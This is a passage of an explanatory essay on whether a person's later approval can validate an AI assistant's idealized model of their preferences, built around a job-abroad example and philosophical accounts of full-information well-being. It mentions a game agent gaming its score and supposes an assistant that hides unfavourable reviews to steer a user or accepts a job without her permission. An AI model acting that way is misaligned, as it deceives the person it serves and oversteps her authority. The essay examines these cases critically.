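# Can people's later endorsement validate an AI's idealized model of their preferences?

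## What an idealized model of preferences is, and how later endorsement would check it

An AI system that acts on someone's behalf can judge what that person wants by what they say or do. Some writers on AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act in line with human aims, have proposed a more demanding standard, which is what the person would want if they had better information, clearer reasoning and time to think. These are the person's *idealized preferences*, and an AI's estimate of them is an *idealized model*. Nobody can observe idealized preferences directly, because the better-informed person does not exist. A natural way to check the model is to act on it and see whether the person approves afterwards. A person's approval of an outcome or decision after living with it is *later endorsement*.

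Suppose Lena is offered a job abroad. The work would be more interesting than her current job, but she knows nobody in the city, and her aging father would stay behind. She can't decide. Her AI assistant has access to years of her messages, and its model of her predicts that a fully informed Lena would take the job. She goes, and two years later she says she is glad. The question is whether this shows that the model was right about her.

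### Why aim at idealized preferences at all

*Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) distinguishes six targets that designers could align an AI with. Lena's assistant would do quite different things depending on which target its designers chose.

| Target | What Lena's assistant would go by |
|---|---|
| Instructions | The literal words of her request, say "write and turn it down" |
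| Expressed intentions | What she means by the request, perhaps declining without closing the door |
| Revealed preferences | Her conduct: she has already passed up two chances to move |
| Informed preferences | What she would want it to do if she were rational and informed |
| Interests | What is best for her, objectively speaking |
| Values | What it morally ought to do, by her own standards or her society's, including what she owes her father |

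Few people think an AI should follow instructions literally. Gabriel recalls King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for, and an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by looping in circles without ever finishing the race. Following the person's intentions instead avoids this problem, but a clear intention can still rest on a mistake. Suppose Lena means to decline because she wrongly believes her qualifications will not count abroad. An assistant that follows her intention would be acting on that mistake.

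An AI can collect observed behaviour, but many reward functions (numerical descriptions of what an agent is after) fit the same behaviour equally well. Lena's two refusals fit a love of home as well as they fit a fear of moving that she would be happy to lose. Past choices also carry little information about situations a person has rarely met, and Lena has never emigrated. Gabriel's more basic objection is that it is unclear why revealed preferences should have any authority. People choose things that harm them because they are ignorant or addicted, or because they give too little weight to the future. They also have wishes about how others should live, and some of these wishes are malicious. People who have had few opportunities may want less because they have got used to having less.

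Informed preferences deal with part of this. An AI that aimed at them could avoid errors that come from missing information and poor reasoning, and might get closer to what people really want. Gabriel sees two problems. The AI has to apply a corrective filter to get from observed preferences to informed ones, so the method is no longer strictly empirical. And a person with full information and skill at choosing means to their ends could still have any end, including harm to themselves or others. He would therefore keep further limits on what the AI may do, and he prefers principles that combine several of the targets.

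The checking problem starts with the filter. Lena's messages are data, but a claim about what she would want *once corrected* goes beyond that data. Two engineers could apply different corrections to the same record and get two different models of what an informed Lena would want, and nobody could tell from the record which model was right.

### How far the idealizing can go

The best-known and most ambitious proposal of this type is *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which argues that a superintelligent AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had matured further through their dealings with one another. Yudkowsky called this humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV. The AI would act where people's extrapolated wishes agree and hold back where they vary widely or conflict. It should "be conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen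 carefully for 'no,'" and would need much stronger agreement to steer people towards a specific future than to keep them out of one.

The idealized preferences of a single person matter more here than agreement among billions, because one person's reaction can't tell us much about that agreement. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, an article on an online reference site, describes these preferences as what a person would want if they knew more, had considered more arguments, and had better self-knowledge and somewhat more self-control. In its simplest example, a friend asks for orange juice from a refrigerator that turns out to hold only lemonade. You bring the lemonade, since your friend would ask for it if they could see the shelf. The other examples depart further from what the person currently wants. A man who wants revenge on a rival family might drop the idea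 after a long talk about what revenge does to civilizations. Someone campaigning to outlaw green shoes, supposedly out of kindness, might stop after seeing bitterness in a printout of their own emotions.

"Informed Lena" could likewise mean several different versions of her. One knows the rents, the visa rules and why the last person left the post. Another has also thought hard about what she owes her father. A third has realised that her reluctance comes mostly from one lonely year at university. These versions might disagree about the job, so the model's prediction that informed Lena would go is incomplete until someone specifies what she has learned or thought through.

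Yudkowsky uses the term "distance" for how far such a process has gone. At short distance, the person would readily agree once somebody explained. At medium distance, they would need extended education and argument before the conclusion looked obvious in retrospect, and at long distance, their present self would find it incomprehensible. The lemonade is at short distance, and so is a prediction about Lena that depends on rents. In such cases the assistant hardly needs a verdict two years later, because it can tell her the facts and see what she decides. Later endorsement becomes attractive as a check when explanation does not bring agreement, but those are also the cases where philosophers most doubt that the informed self speaks for the actual person.

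### The check, step by step

Yudkowsky points out that a person's volition can't be read off directly, so someone has to construct a model of it. Calling a procedure an extrapolation of someone's wishes doesn't make it one. Yudkowsky imagines a procedure that replaces a man named Fred with a potted plant and decodes the waving of its leaves. A more plausible procedure could be wrong in ways that are much harder to see, so its users need some way to test its output.

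The example of Fred also shows why hindsight seems like a way to test the model. Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Yudkowsky gives several reasons why handing over box A would not really be helping. Some concern Fred's reaction. He would be disappointed on opening box A and wish he had chosen B, which would have satisfied him. The others concern what he wanted or would have chosen. He wanted "the box containing the diamond" all along, and he would have picked B if he had known where the diamond was. These reasons all agree because they all depend on where the diamond is. The hindsight check assumes the same agreement in other cases, so it uses people's observable reactions as a stand-in for the informed choices that no one can observe.

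For Lena it would go like this:

1. The assistant builds a model of her from her messages, her past choices and general knowledge of how people deal with moving abroad.
2. From the model it predicts what an informed Lena would want, namely to take the job.
3. It acts on the prediction or advises her to. In this case it advises, and Lena signs the contract herself. An assistant with more power over her affairs could have accepted for her.
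4. Lena lives with the result for two years.
5. She says she is glad, and someone (the developer, or Lena herself) takes her answer as a verdict on the model.

The prediction in step 2 is about a hypothetical, fully informed Lena, but the answer in step 5 comes from the real Lena after two years abroad. To use the answer to check the prediction, the checker has to assume that the real Lena is a fair substitute for the hypothetical one. In one respect she is an excellent substitute, since she knows the work and the city better than any briefing could have taught her. But a fully informed Lena would also know how the two years at home would have gone. The real Lena can't find this out, whereas Fred can open the other box.

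It is also unclear how much an "informed" person knows. In Arbital's formulation, people know everything the AI knew. Suppose Lena's employer collapses after a year, for reasons nobody could have foreseen, and she wishes she had stayed at home. Her regret counts against the model if the informed Lena was supposed to know how things would turn out, but not if she knew only what the assistant knew when it gave its advice. A developer has to decide which is meant before asking Lena anything, because otherwise almost any answer she gives can be interpreted as consistent with the model.

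Predicting that an informed Lena would choose the job is also different from predicting that the actual Lena will end up pleased with it, and an assistant could get one right and the other wrong. Suppose her idealized preferences favoured staying, but she went, settled in and is now sincerely glad. This is a *false endorsement*, which is later approval of an outcome that the person's idealized preferences did not favour, and an observer could not tell it apart from approval of an outcome they did favour.

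### Three things "validate" could mean

People who say that Lena's gladness validates the model, or validates what the assistant did, may have any of three claims in mind.

They may mean that her approval is *evidence*. On this reading, the model was already right or wrong on the day she left, and what she says two years later helps us judge which. That evidence can mislead, and it is weak if she would have been glad whatever she did.

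They may mean that her approval is *part of what makes the outcome good for her*, as well as evidence that it is good. A life that a person endorses may be better for them than an otherwise identical life that they don't endorse. This could be true even if the model was badly wrong about what she would have wanted beforehand. It also gives an AI a reason to bring about her approval, which is strange if that approval is supposed to test the AI's model.

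Or they may mean that her approval works as *permission after the fact*, much as a client can ratify a contract that an agent signed without authority. This matters most when the assistant did something that needed permission. Lena has little to ratify if it only gave honest advice, but a good deal if it accepted the job in her name while she was still hesitating. In that case, it is far from obvious that her being happy with the result is enough to ratify what it did.

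One of these claims can easily be true when another is false. Suppose Lena had given the assistant full authority to decide, and she is now miserable abroad. Her misery may well be a sign that the model was wrong, but the assistant still had her permission. Or suppose the assistant acted without her knowledge or permission, and she is delighted. Her delight may be decent evidence about the model without excusing what the assistant did. Whether later endorsement can validate an idealized *model* is primarily a question about evidence, but arguments for relying on endorsement often get some of their force from the other two claims.

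### What exactly she approves of

"I'm glad" doesn't specify what Lena is glad about. She may approve of the *outcome* because she likes her life in the new city. She may approve of the *decision* because she thinks moving was the right choice given what she knew at the time. Or she may approve of the *AI's influence*, the way the assistant led her to that choice.

Someone can easily hold one of these attitudes without the others. Lena might love the city and think she was reckless to leave with no savings. If her employer had collapsed, she might hate the outcome and still defend the choice. Or she might be content with both the city and the choice, then resent how she got there when she learns that the assistant showed her the cheerful reviews of the firm and left out the ones about staff turnover. Her life abroad would be the same, but she would know how the assistant had influenced her,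 so her approval of that influence means little unless she has this knowledge.

Of the three, approval of the decision is closest to what the model predicted, since the prediction was about a choice. But people usually ask "are you glad you went?", and a person who is enjoying life will tend to say yes whatever they think of the choice. To test the model, a checker would have to ask Lena about the decision separately and remind her of what she knew when she made it.

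### Reflective endorsement in developers' published standards

AI companies already use standards of this kind. Anthropic trains its AI model Claude partly on *Claude's Constitution*, a long document describing the values and behaviour the company intends for it. The version dated January 21, 2026 (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) says that Claude should not encourage reliance on itself where this is not in the person's genuine interest, and that reliance is acceptable if it is of a kind the person "would endorse on reflection". A user who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it, and in that case relying on Claude is fine. The case is different if the user has said they want to improve their own skills. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can provide it while showing that it cares about the person having other sources of support.

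The word "would" means that Claude has to judge during the conversation what the person would endorse, using a small idealized model of them, without anyone waiting two years to see whether they do. In the next paragraph, Askell and colleagues also hope that people will actually leave their interactions with Claude feeling better off. The two standards can diverge. A lonely user may feel better after each evening's conversation but, looking back honestly on a year of them, wish they had called a friend. In the same document, Askell and colleagues warn Claude against assuming too much about what a user "really" wants, and tell it to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous.

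OpenAI draws the line more explicitly in its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, updated on October 29, 2026. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argued that as models take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions and values as well as their specific instructions. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, quotes the passage that limits this. GPT, OpenAI's model, should consider how a user might respond to relevant information or a chance to think more deliberately, and it may point out, for example, that the user could regret sending an angry email. But it should not mistake its forecast of what the user will decide for "a decision the user has already made". Under that rule, an assistant could tell Lena that it expects her to regret staying, and explain why, but it could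 not accept the job for her because of that prediction. Step 3 of the check would then be only advice, and whatever she felt two years later would be about a choice she had made herself.

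## Whether the fully informed self speaks for the actual person

Lena's assistant based its advice on what an informed Lena would want. Even if it predicted this perfectly, the actual Lena could ask why that should matter to her, since she isn't the informed Lena and may never become her. Many philosophers think it matters a great deal. They defend a *full-information account*, on which a person's good depends on what a fully informed version of that person would want for them. Critics reply that no such version could exist, or that people would have no reason to listen to it. If the critics are right, later endorsement would test a model of the wrong thing.

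### Mill's judges, Brandt's therapy and Railton's advisor

John Stuart Mill believed that some pleasures are better than others, and not just stronger or longer lasting. In *Utilitarianism* (1861), he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. If all or nearly all clearly prefer one, and not because they feel morally obliged to, that one is more desirable. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, Sobel (2009) credits this test with helping to inspire later full-information accounts, because the preferences of well-acquainted people settle which option is better, whatever else is true of the options. Mill's judges were real people, and he discounted anyone who had lost the capacity for one of the two pleasures, which he thought happened easily. By that standard, Lena may be a doubtful judge after two years abroad. If Sunday lunch at her father's house no longer appeals to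 her at all, she isn't equally open to both lives.

Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), replaced the experienced judge with one whose desires have been corrected. In what Brandt called cognitive psychotherapy, a person repeatedly and vividly calls to mind the facts relevant to a desire, at times when those facts can affect it. Brandt counts the desire as rational if it survives this process and irrational if it fades. Lena might remind herself, whenever she dreads moving, that the dread goes back to one lonely year at university. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, complains that Brandt's account is "inherently retrospective" because it evaluates desires a person already has and gives no help with desires that first appear when the person acts. Lena has few desires yet about a city where she has never lived.

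In *Moral Realism*, Railton (1986) imagines giving a person, A, unlimited powers of thought and imagination and complete knowledge of his own body, mind, history and surroundings. Railton calls the result A+, and philosophers often call such a figure an *ideal advisor*. Railton asks what A+ would want A to want if A+ were in A's position. He doesn't ask what A+ wants for himself, because the two have different needs. For instance, A may badly need more information, which would be of no use to A+.

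His example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels wretched in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk, which is hard to digest, would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, his fully informed self, knows this. He also knows that Lonnie doesn't much fancy clear drinks, but would still want Lonnie to want them.

Railton thinks clear drinks are good for Lonnie because of facts about his body, tastes and situation. Lonnie-Plus recommends them because he knows those facts, but his recommendation isn't what makes them good. Railton compares this to radioactive decay. A perfectly informed observer would give a certain rate of decay a probability of one in five because the physics makes that the probability, and it would do so even if nobody were estimating anything. On this version of the account, there are facts about what is good for Lena that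 an AI could try to discover, even though Lena-Plus is hypothetical.

People can discover some of their interests through experience. In Railton's story, Lonnie drinks milk and feels worse. Then he happens to see a sign for 7-Up, buys some, finds the familiar taste consoling and wakes up the next morning much better. After more trips like this, he comes to want clear drinks when he is ill abroad. Railton calls this the wants/interests mechanism, and it is close to a hindsight check without any AI. He expects people to be better judges of their own interests than third parties are, other things being equal. But he also considers the mechanism unreliable, especially where an interest affects how someone feels only indirectly, and he thinks a person can easily live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests. Lonnie feels the effect of the milk almost at once,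 but it may be ten years before Lena feels the full effect of leaving her father.

In *Facts and Values*, another paper from 1986, Railton connects a person's good with their wants because something could hardly be good for *them* if it could not attract or engage them even when they were rational and aware. He calls a theory that ignores this "intolerably alienating", a phrase Sobel quotes. Noggle, in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, describes a similar intuition, that the ends by which we judge how well someone's life has gone must not be completely alien to that person's own ends. The proviso about being rational and aware makes Railton's requirement weaker than it may sound, since the improved version of the person may be the only one who finds the thing attractive. The actual Lena could dislike the job abroad for the rest of her life, and the job could still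 meet Railton's requirement.

### Whether one advisor could know many lives

Lena's ideal advisor has to know what each of the lives open to her would be like. Sobel (1994) argued in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* that this approach is unworkable. Gwern's *Against utilitarianism* lays out the argument as a tree of cases. The advisor could learn about the lives from descriptions, but some experiences may contain information that a person can get only by having them, so the advisor would have to live the lives herself.

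In the serial version, Lena-Plus lives each life in turn and remembers them all. Sobel points out that an advisor who had already experienced many first kisses couldn't experience the next one as someone who had never kissed anyone would. Similarly, if Lena-Plus first lives the life at home and nurses her father through his last illness, she will begin the life abroad grieving for him, even though in that life he is alive and phones every Sunday.

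The amnesia version removes Lena-Plus's memories before each life and restores them afterwards. This avoids the grief, but she may give different verdicts at different times. After ten years abroad she finds the life at home cramped, and after ten years at home she finds the life abroad selfish. When she remembers both, she still needs a standard for comparing them, and each life has left her with a different one. Sobel also suggested that an advisor might go insane from the difficulty of the choices, or despise her actual self so much that she wished it dead. Gwern dismisses these suggestions as anthropomorphism, and they do seem the weakest part of the case, since a philosopher can imagine an advisor with as steady a temperament as they like.

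Connie Rosati reached a similar conclusion in *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995). Norlin (1995), reviewing her paper, illustrates the problem by contrasting it with a choice of ice cream. Someone who chooses licorice over peach still has the same tastes afterwards, but someone deciding whether to be attentive to other people's feelings or stubbornly oblivious to them is also choosing which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle. To appreciate both lives fully, an advisor would have to change so completely from one to the other that she would have no personality of her own left with which to prefer either. Norlin thinks Rosati shows only that people run into vexing problems when they try to imagine such an advisor, not that the advisor is impossible.

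Defenders of full-information accounts have mostly answered by asking less of the advisor. Gwern describes several such replies. Stephen Campbell, in a 2006 master's thesis, had the advisor compare lives in pairs and accepted a ranking that is "accurate, even if not perfectly precise", since nobody compares ice-cream flavours perfectly either. Anton Tupa, in a doctoral thesis that same year, argued that a judge could assess a life without adopting the viewpoint of the person living it. Gwern himself argues that the objection fails if the advisor is allowed to be wrong sometimes. A reader who commented on his summary proposed that if some well-informed versions of a person recommend one life and others another, the two lives are incomparable.

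These replies may well rescue the theory, but the last one raises a problem for the hindsight check. Suppose the two lives are incomparable for Lena. Then an informed Lena has no settled preference, and the prediction that she would choose the job was wrong. But Lena might be glad after going, and might have been equally glad after staying, so her gladness would not reveal the mistake.

### Choosing what the advisor knows

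Brandt limited the relevant facts to those available to the science of the person's own day. Don Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), objected that this makes a person's good depend implausibly on the date. A heavy smoker in 1900 could have completed Brandt's therapy and kept smoking, but it would be odd to conclude that smoking was good for him until studies showed its harm. According to Gwern, Loeb's worry about an advisor who knows everything is that learning enough would take lifetimes.

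David Velleman raised a different difficulty in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"* (1988). People have to receive facts in some form, such as words, pictures or numbers, and the form affects what they then want. Lena could learn that a man of her father's age has perhaps a one in three chance of falling in a given year, or she could picture him lying on the kitchen floor with the phone out of reach. Both are accurate, but they may leave her with different desires. More information won't settle which form to use, because that information has to come in some form too.

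Philosophers don't agree on what else to correct. Heathwood's *Desire-Based Theories of Reasons, Pleasure, and Welfare* mentions being relevantly informed about one's options, vividly imagining what each would be like, and going through Brandt's therapy. Engineers choosing which corrections Lena's assistant should make would face the same disagreement.

Joe Carlsmith, who later co-wrote Claude's constitution, took this worry further in a 2021 essay on the limits of idealized values. He imagines an altruist who learns that a certain novel regularly turns its readers into egoists, and would do the same to him. The novel contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. It is unclear whether becoming fully informed includes reading it. Beforehand, he would call its effect brainwashing, but afterwards he would say it had opened his eyes. Someone who believes in independent facts about value can say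 that one of these judgments is true. But Carlsmith is examining the view that there are no such facts, and that a person's idealized attitudes make things valuable for that person.

He looks for something else that could identify the right way to idealize a person. Full information isn't enough, because a fully informed person may still have conflicting wants, and the facts don't determine which should give way. The person's present views about self-improvement might decide it, but people are often torn about those too, and they can be mistaken about how they ought to improve. The remaining option is to use the views the person would have after idealization, which is circular. It also makes approval too easy to get. Someone turned into a paperclip maximiser would probably approve of the process that changed them, because it left them caring about paperclips. So even if a developer could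 create the idealized Lena and interview her, her approval of what she had become would prove very little.

### Why a subjectivist would idealize at all

Full-information accounts usually belong to subjectivism, the family of theories on which a person's own attitudes make things good for them. In *Why Idealize?* (2005), David Enoch asks why a subjectivist should want improved attitudes. We charge a watch's battery so that the watch keeps track of the time, which doesn't depend on the watch. If the watch's reading *made* it a certain time, any reading would be correct and we would not have this reason to charge the battery. Similarly, a person's desires need correcting if they are meant to track what is good for that person, but a subjectivist thinks those desires determine what is good for them.

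Enoch concludes that subjectivists face a dilemma. They have a natural reason to go by actual desires, but people desire things that are plainly bad for them. Idealized desires give more believable answers, but subjectivists seem to have no other reason for using them. He allows that a subjectivist who openly sets out to revise our ordinary ideas about value is in a better position.

Sobel, who had argued in 1994 that full information was unworkable, defended idealization against Enoch in 2009. He gives the advisor information because people often want things as they falsely imagine them to be. A woman may want to marry her high-school sweetheart without knowing that they would make each other miserable, so her desire isn't really for the marriage as it would be. Sobel compares the advisor to an ice-cream taster who cleanses the palate between samples and varies their order to get an accurate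 impression of each flavour. Taking these precautions doesn't require anyone to decide in advance which flavour is the right one to like.

This is a good answer to Enoch, and it also explains why later endorsement seems worth having. By living abroad, Lena gets the kind of accurate impression that Sobel wants his advisor to have, but of only one of the two lives. Sobel's answer depends on idealization being able to provide an accurate forecast. If his own earlier arguments show that it can't, he accepts that the reason for idealizing disappears.

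Sobel also describes Donald Hubin's alternative, which does without the advisor and relies on the intrinsic desires a person actually has, meaning the things they want for their own sake. When someone gets what they thought they wanted and is disappointed, the disappointment is a sign that they never intrinsically desired it, but doesn't make this true. If Lena is lonely abroad, she may learn that she never cared much about interesting work and mostly wanted good company. This view suits the hindsight check well, because her reaction is evidence about the desires she had when she decided. But Sobel also describes someone who has no desire for pineapple and would love it if they tasted it. That reaction is hard to trace to an earlier desire, unless we credit the person with a general wish for whatever turns out to be delicious.

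More recently, Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, asked how an outsider could know what the informed self would want. David is miserable in a foreign country and wants to turn on the radio, which has only dull news. He has no idea that there is a music festival near his apartment. Would David-Plus want him to go? Zhuang argues that every answer gets Railton into difficulty:

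- Perhaps we can tell only if we already know that music is good for David. Then the account is circular.
- Perhaps we can tell because David is already a fan of music. Then his good depends on his present state of mind, and Railton wanted it to be independent of that.
- Perhaps we can tell because David *would* become a fan if he were fully informed. Then the festival may do nothing for David as he is now.

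The second charge seems weak. Railton wants a person's good to be independent of what anyone *believes* about it, but he lets it depend on the person's tastes, which are facts about them like any others. The third is more serious. An assistant that has read years of Lena's messages can notice what she already loves. To go beyond that, it has to predict what she would come to love, and it needs a reason why this should count for the Lena who is asking for advice.

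### The advisor as a stranger

According to the *alienation objection*, what an idealized self wants may be foreign to the actual person, and so not good for them. In Norlin's version of Rosati's argument, a woman freely points out her friends' faults and doesn't notice how uncomfortable this makes them. Her ideal advisor has to understand their discomfort, which requires empathy. But an empathetic advisor will care about things the actual woman doesn't. She may be no more moved by the advice than someone who hates chocolate would be to hear that an imaginary, chocolate-obsessed version of themselves wants them to order chocolate pie.

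So giving the advisor information can also change what she cares about. Railton tries to limit this effect by asking the advisor what she would want in the actual person's place, with the actual person's tastes. But he concedes in a footnote that the advisor may be psychologically unable to set her own desires aside. He calls this a measurement problem, because giving people the knowledge they need to reveal their interests may disturb those interests. He recommends a "perturbation theory" to deal with it, but doesn't supply one.

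Sobel thinks people exaggerate the problem. If someone would love butter pecan ice cream, it suits them, even if they have never heard of it and don't want it now. Visitors ask local people where to eat, and it would be strange to refuse to ask for fear of acquiring alien desires. This argument is convincing for ice cream and restaurants, where the information leaves the person's character much the same. It doesn't answer Rosati, whose examples are choices that change the chooser.

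In *The Normative Authority of Our Fully Informed Judgments*, Beaulieu (1997) partly answers Rosati's objection that full-information accounts identify a person with their current motivations and so can't deal properly with the question of what kind of person to be. Beaulieu replies that a person's ideals are among their motivations. If the tactless woman sometimes wishes she were kinder, a kinder advisor speaks for part of her, but if she has no such wish, the objection still stands.

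A being with full information would need a mind far beyond any human's, so Carlsmith imagines a version of himself with a brain the size of a galaxy. "Galaxy Joe" wants to fill the world with patterns of light bouncing between tiny mirrors. Galaxy Joe admits that he can't explain the appeal, but says it is a bit like happiness, perhaps a bit like abstract jazz, and probably not conscious. The ordinary Joe could create a world of happy puppies instead, and he can at least see why that would be nice. He knows that he would agree with Galaxy Joe if he went through the process that produced Galaxy Joe, but he doesn't know whether that process would give him insight or just turn him into somebody else.

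Carlsmith doesn't give up on idealized selves because of this. He thinks most of the plausible ones will agree on some things (very few would want to spend their lives eating bricks) and that such agreement is worth taking seriously. But he treats them as candidate advisors whom he may consult or refuse. When a friend was upset by the thought that his own idealized self might turn out to be like Voldemort, Carlsmith answered that the friend could reject that self. If this is right, an assistant that correctly predicts what an informed Lena would want has given the actual Lena interesting advice, which she is still free to turn down.

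### Whether the actual person's endorsement is a cure

If the trouble with the advisor is that she is a stranger, the obvious remedy is to ask the person who lives the life. Bykvist, in *Well-Being and Changing Preferences*, holds that how good a life is for you depends on how you feel about it while you are leading it, not on how you would have felt about it had you never led it. This favours asking Lena in her second year abroad over asking any imagined advisor. But Bykvist also argues that your preference between two lives doesn't determine which of them is better for you. He can therefore take Lena's word that she likes her life, but not that it is better than the life she would have had at home.

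In *Sovereign Virtue* (2000), Ronald Dworkin argues that nothing can make someone's life better if they think it worthless. He treats a person's approval as a condition of the benefit, rather than a bonus added to whatever value the thing already had. A misanthrope surrounded by affectionate people gets little from their love if he despises it. Dworkin used this *endorsement constraint* to argue against governments forcing people into supposedly better lives. He anticipated the reply that people might come to approve of the change after being forced into it, and argued that their approval doesn't count if whoever secured it did so by weakening their ability to reflect on the change.

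On Dworkin's view, if Lena continues to find her new life worthless, it hasn't made her better off, whatever an ideal advisor would have recommended. If she is glad she moved, that removes one obstacle to the claim that the move was good for her but doesn't prove it, since she may be glad about something of little value. Dworkin's constraint also doesn't determine whether an informed Lena would have chosen to go.

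L. W. Sumner gives endorsement a larger role in *Welfare, Happiness, and Ethics* (1996). He keeps the hedonist emphasis on a person's satisfaction with their life, but adds that the satisfaction must be informed and autonomous. Suppose a woman is happy for years with a partner who is secretly deceiving her, and then finds out. Sumner leaves it to her to decide how much the deception matters. She may say that those years were a sham, or that they were good all the same. Information is relevant if it would change her assessment. The autonomy condition excludes satisfaction that comes from indoctrination, or from having learned to expect very little.

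Endorsement by the actual person is probably the best answer to the alienation objection. She lives the life, judges it by her own standards, and doesn't need superhuman intelligence to do so. But whether her endorsement counts as informed still depends on a hypothetical. Suppose Lena is glad that she moved, and doesn't know that her assistant left out the reviews about staff turnover. Her gladness is informed, in Sumner's sense, only if it would survive her finding out. To learn whether it would, somebody has to either tell her or predict how she would react.

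### Who is doing the endorsing

Anyone who uses endorsement as a check therefore faces a dilemma. They can ask the actual Lena, but she may still lack the information that her original judgment was missing. Suppose an informed Lena would have stayed at home because she would have known that her father hides how badly he is coping. After two years abroad, the actual Lena has learned a lot about the city but still doesn't know this about her father. She calls him every week, hears that everything is fine, and is glad she went.

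Or they can ask what a fully informed Lena would say about those two years. Nobody can interview that Lena, so the assistant has to predict her answer from its model. But if the model underestimated how much Lena cares about her father when it predicted that she would choose the job, it will repeat that error when it predicts that she would approve of having taken it. The two predictions will agree, but that won't show that either is right.

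A more modest idealization partly avoids this problem. As Norlin points out, Rosati's arguments target accounts in which the advisor knows *everything* about her options. Rosati herself refers to "ordinary optimal conditions", meaning roughly that the person isn't upset and knows whatever can be found out at the time. Sobel notes that Bernard Williams, who had a similar theory about reasons for action, required only that the person have no false beliefs. A real person can come reasonably close to conditions like these.

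Suppose that before Lena left, the developers wrote down what an informed Lena would know: what the reviews say, how healthy her father is and what the job involves. Two years later, they make sure the actual Lena knows these things. She reads the reviews the assistant left out. With her father's permission, his doctor talks to her frankly about his health. The developers wait for an ordinary week, when she is neither homesick nor freshly promoted, and then ask whether she thinks she made the right decision. Her answer comes from the actual Lena, who now has the knowledge they were worried she lacked, and no part of it comes from the model.

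Some of the earlier problems return on a smaller scale. Lena still hasn't lived through the two years at home, and if the assistant describes them to her, the model being tested will influence the description. Her brother or an old colleague would be a more independent source. The form and order of the information may also affect her answer. Railton suggested that a large change in someone's beliefs could be broken into a series of small ones, with the person's desires changing predictably at each step, but only if the order made no difference in the end. He admitted that this was "a big 'if'". Developers could give the information in different orders to several people in Lena's position and see whether their answers differed. If they did, the claim about what such a person would want if informed would be incomplete unless it specified the order.

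This method can't test a prediction that depends on knowledge or sensitivity Lena could never acquire. Such predictions are at what Yudkowsky called long distance, where the person's present self would find the conclusion incomprehensible. Galaxy Joe's mirrors are an extreme case. Developers who want Lena's answer to count for or against their model have to limit its predictions to what she would want after learning things somebody could tell her.

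## How much approval or regret can show about the model

Suppose the developers have settled what an informed Lena would know, so their model's prediction that she would take the job is either right or wrong. Lena took the job, and two years later she either approves of the decision or regrets it. Her reaction is evidence about the prediction in the way that a blood test result is evidence about a disease. Doctors can't see the disease, and the result depends partly on whether the disease is there and partly on other things.

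Lena's answer can mislead in two ways, just as a blood test can miss a disease or indicate one that isn't there. *False endorsement* is approval when the model was wrong about her. *False regret* is regret when the model was right, for instance because her employer collapsed for reasons no briefing could have covered. Forecasting errors, unreliable memories and adapting tastes may make false endorsement common, but we only need to know how often each error occurs to work out how strong her answer is as evidence about the model.

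### What one answer is worth

Imagine 100 people in Lena's position, all of whom take a job abroad on the assistant's advice. Suppose the model is right about 60 of them. When it is right, 90% of people approve afterwards, and when it is wrong, 70% still approve. (These rates are invented for illustration.)

| | Approve | Regret | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model right | 54 | 6 | 60 |
| Model wrong | 28 | 12 | 40 |
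| Total | 82 | 18 | 100 |

Before Lena answers, the probability that the model is right about her is 0.6. The model was right about 54 of the 82 people who approve, so if she approves, the probability rises to about 0.66. It was right about only six of the 18 who regret going, so if she regrets it, the probability falls to about 0.33. The developers therefore learn very little from her approval, even if it is sincere and rests on two years' experience.

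A quicker way to do this calculation uses the *likelihood ratio*, which is the probability of an answer if the model is right divided by its probability if the model is wrong. The ratio is 0.9/0.7, or about 1.29, for approval and 0.1/0.3, or one third, for regret. A probability of 0.6 equals odds of 1.5 to 1. After approval, multiplying those odds by 1.29 gives about 1.93 to 1, which is a probability of 0.66 again. After regret, multiplying them by one third gives 0.5 to 1, or 0.33.

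Medical tests are often far more informative than this. Habibzadeh (2025), in *Diagnostic tests performance indices*, gives the example of a blood test for prostate cancer with a likelihood ratio of about 10 for a positive result. If an 80-year-old man has an 80% chance of having the disease before the test, a positive result raises it to 97%. For a 25-year-old with a prior chance of 0.5%, the same result leaves the chance below 5%. The prior matters for Lena too. An assistant that has read ten years of her messages may warrant a higher starting probability than one that has read a week of them, and the same "yes" from her would then leave the two with different final probabilities.

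The value of her approval depends heavily on how often people approve when the model is wrong:

| Approval rate when the model is wrong | Probability that it is right if Lena approves | Probability that it is right if Lena regrets going |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 0.7 | 0.66 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0.82 | 0.18 |

In the top row, people approve just as often when the model is wrong as when it is right, so neither approval nor regret helps show whether the model is right. Looking only at cases where the model is right can hide this. A developer could truthfully report that 90% of people in those cases were glad they took the model's advice, but that figure is the same in all three rows.

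Regret is stronger evidence than approval in the second and third rows, and developers could strengthen it by asking what the regret is about. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how AI conversations can weaken people's control over their own decisions, counts regret only if the user connects it to having acted on the AI's guidance. It excludes regret that users blame on another adviser, their own independent choice or life circumstances. Suppose a similar rule cut regret from 10% to 2% among people the model got right, and from 30% to 20% among people it got wrong. Regret that met the rule would then lower the probability that the model is right from 0.6 to about 0.13. But the rule relies on people knowing what influenced them. If Lena never learns that her assistant left out the reviews about staff turnover, she may blame her own poor judgment, and the rule would then exclude her regret.

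### From one person to many users

If 82% of a company's many users approve, that doesn't show that its model is right 82% of the time. Epidemiologists know the same mistake from screening tests. *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) shows that the share of people who test positive is a bad estimate of the share who have the disease, and gives a way to correct it.

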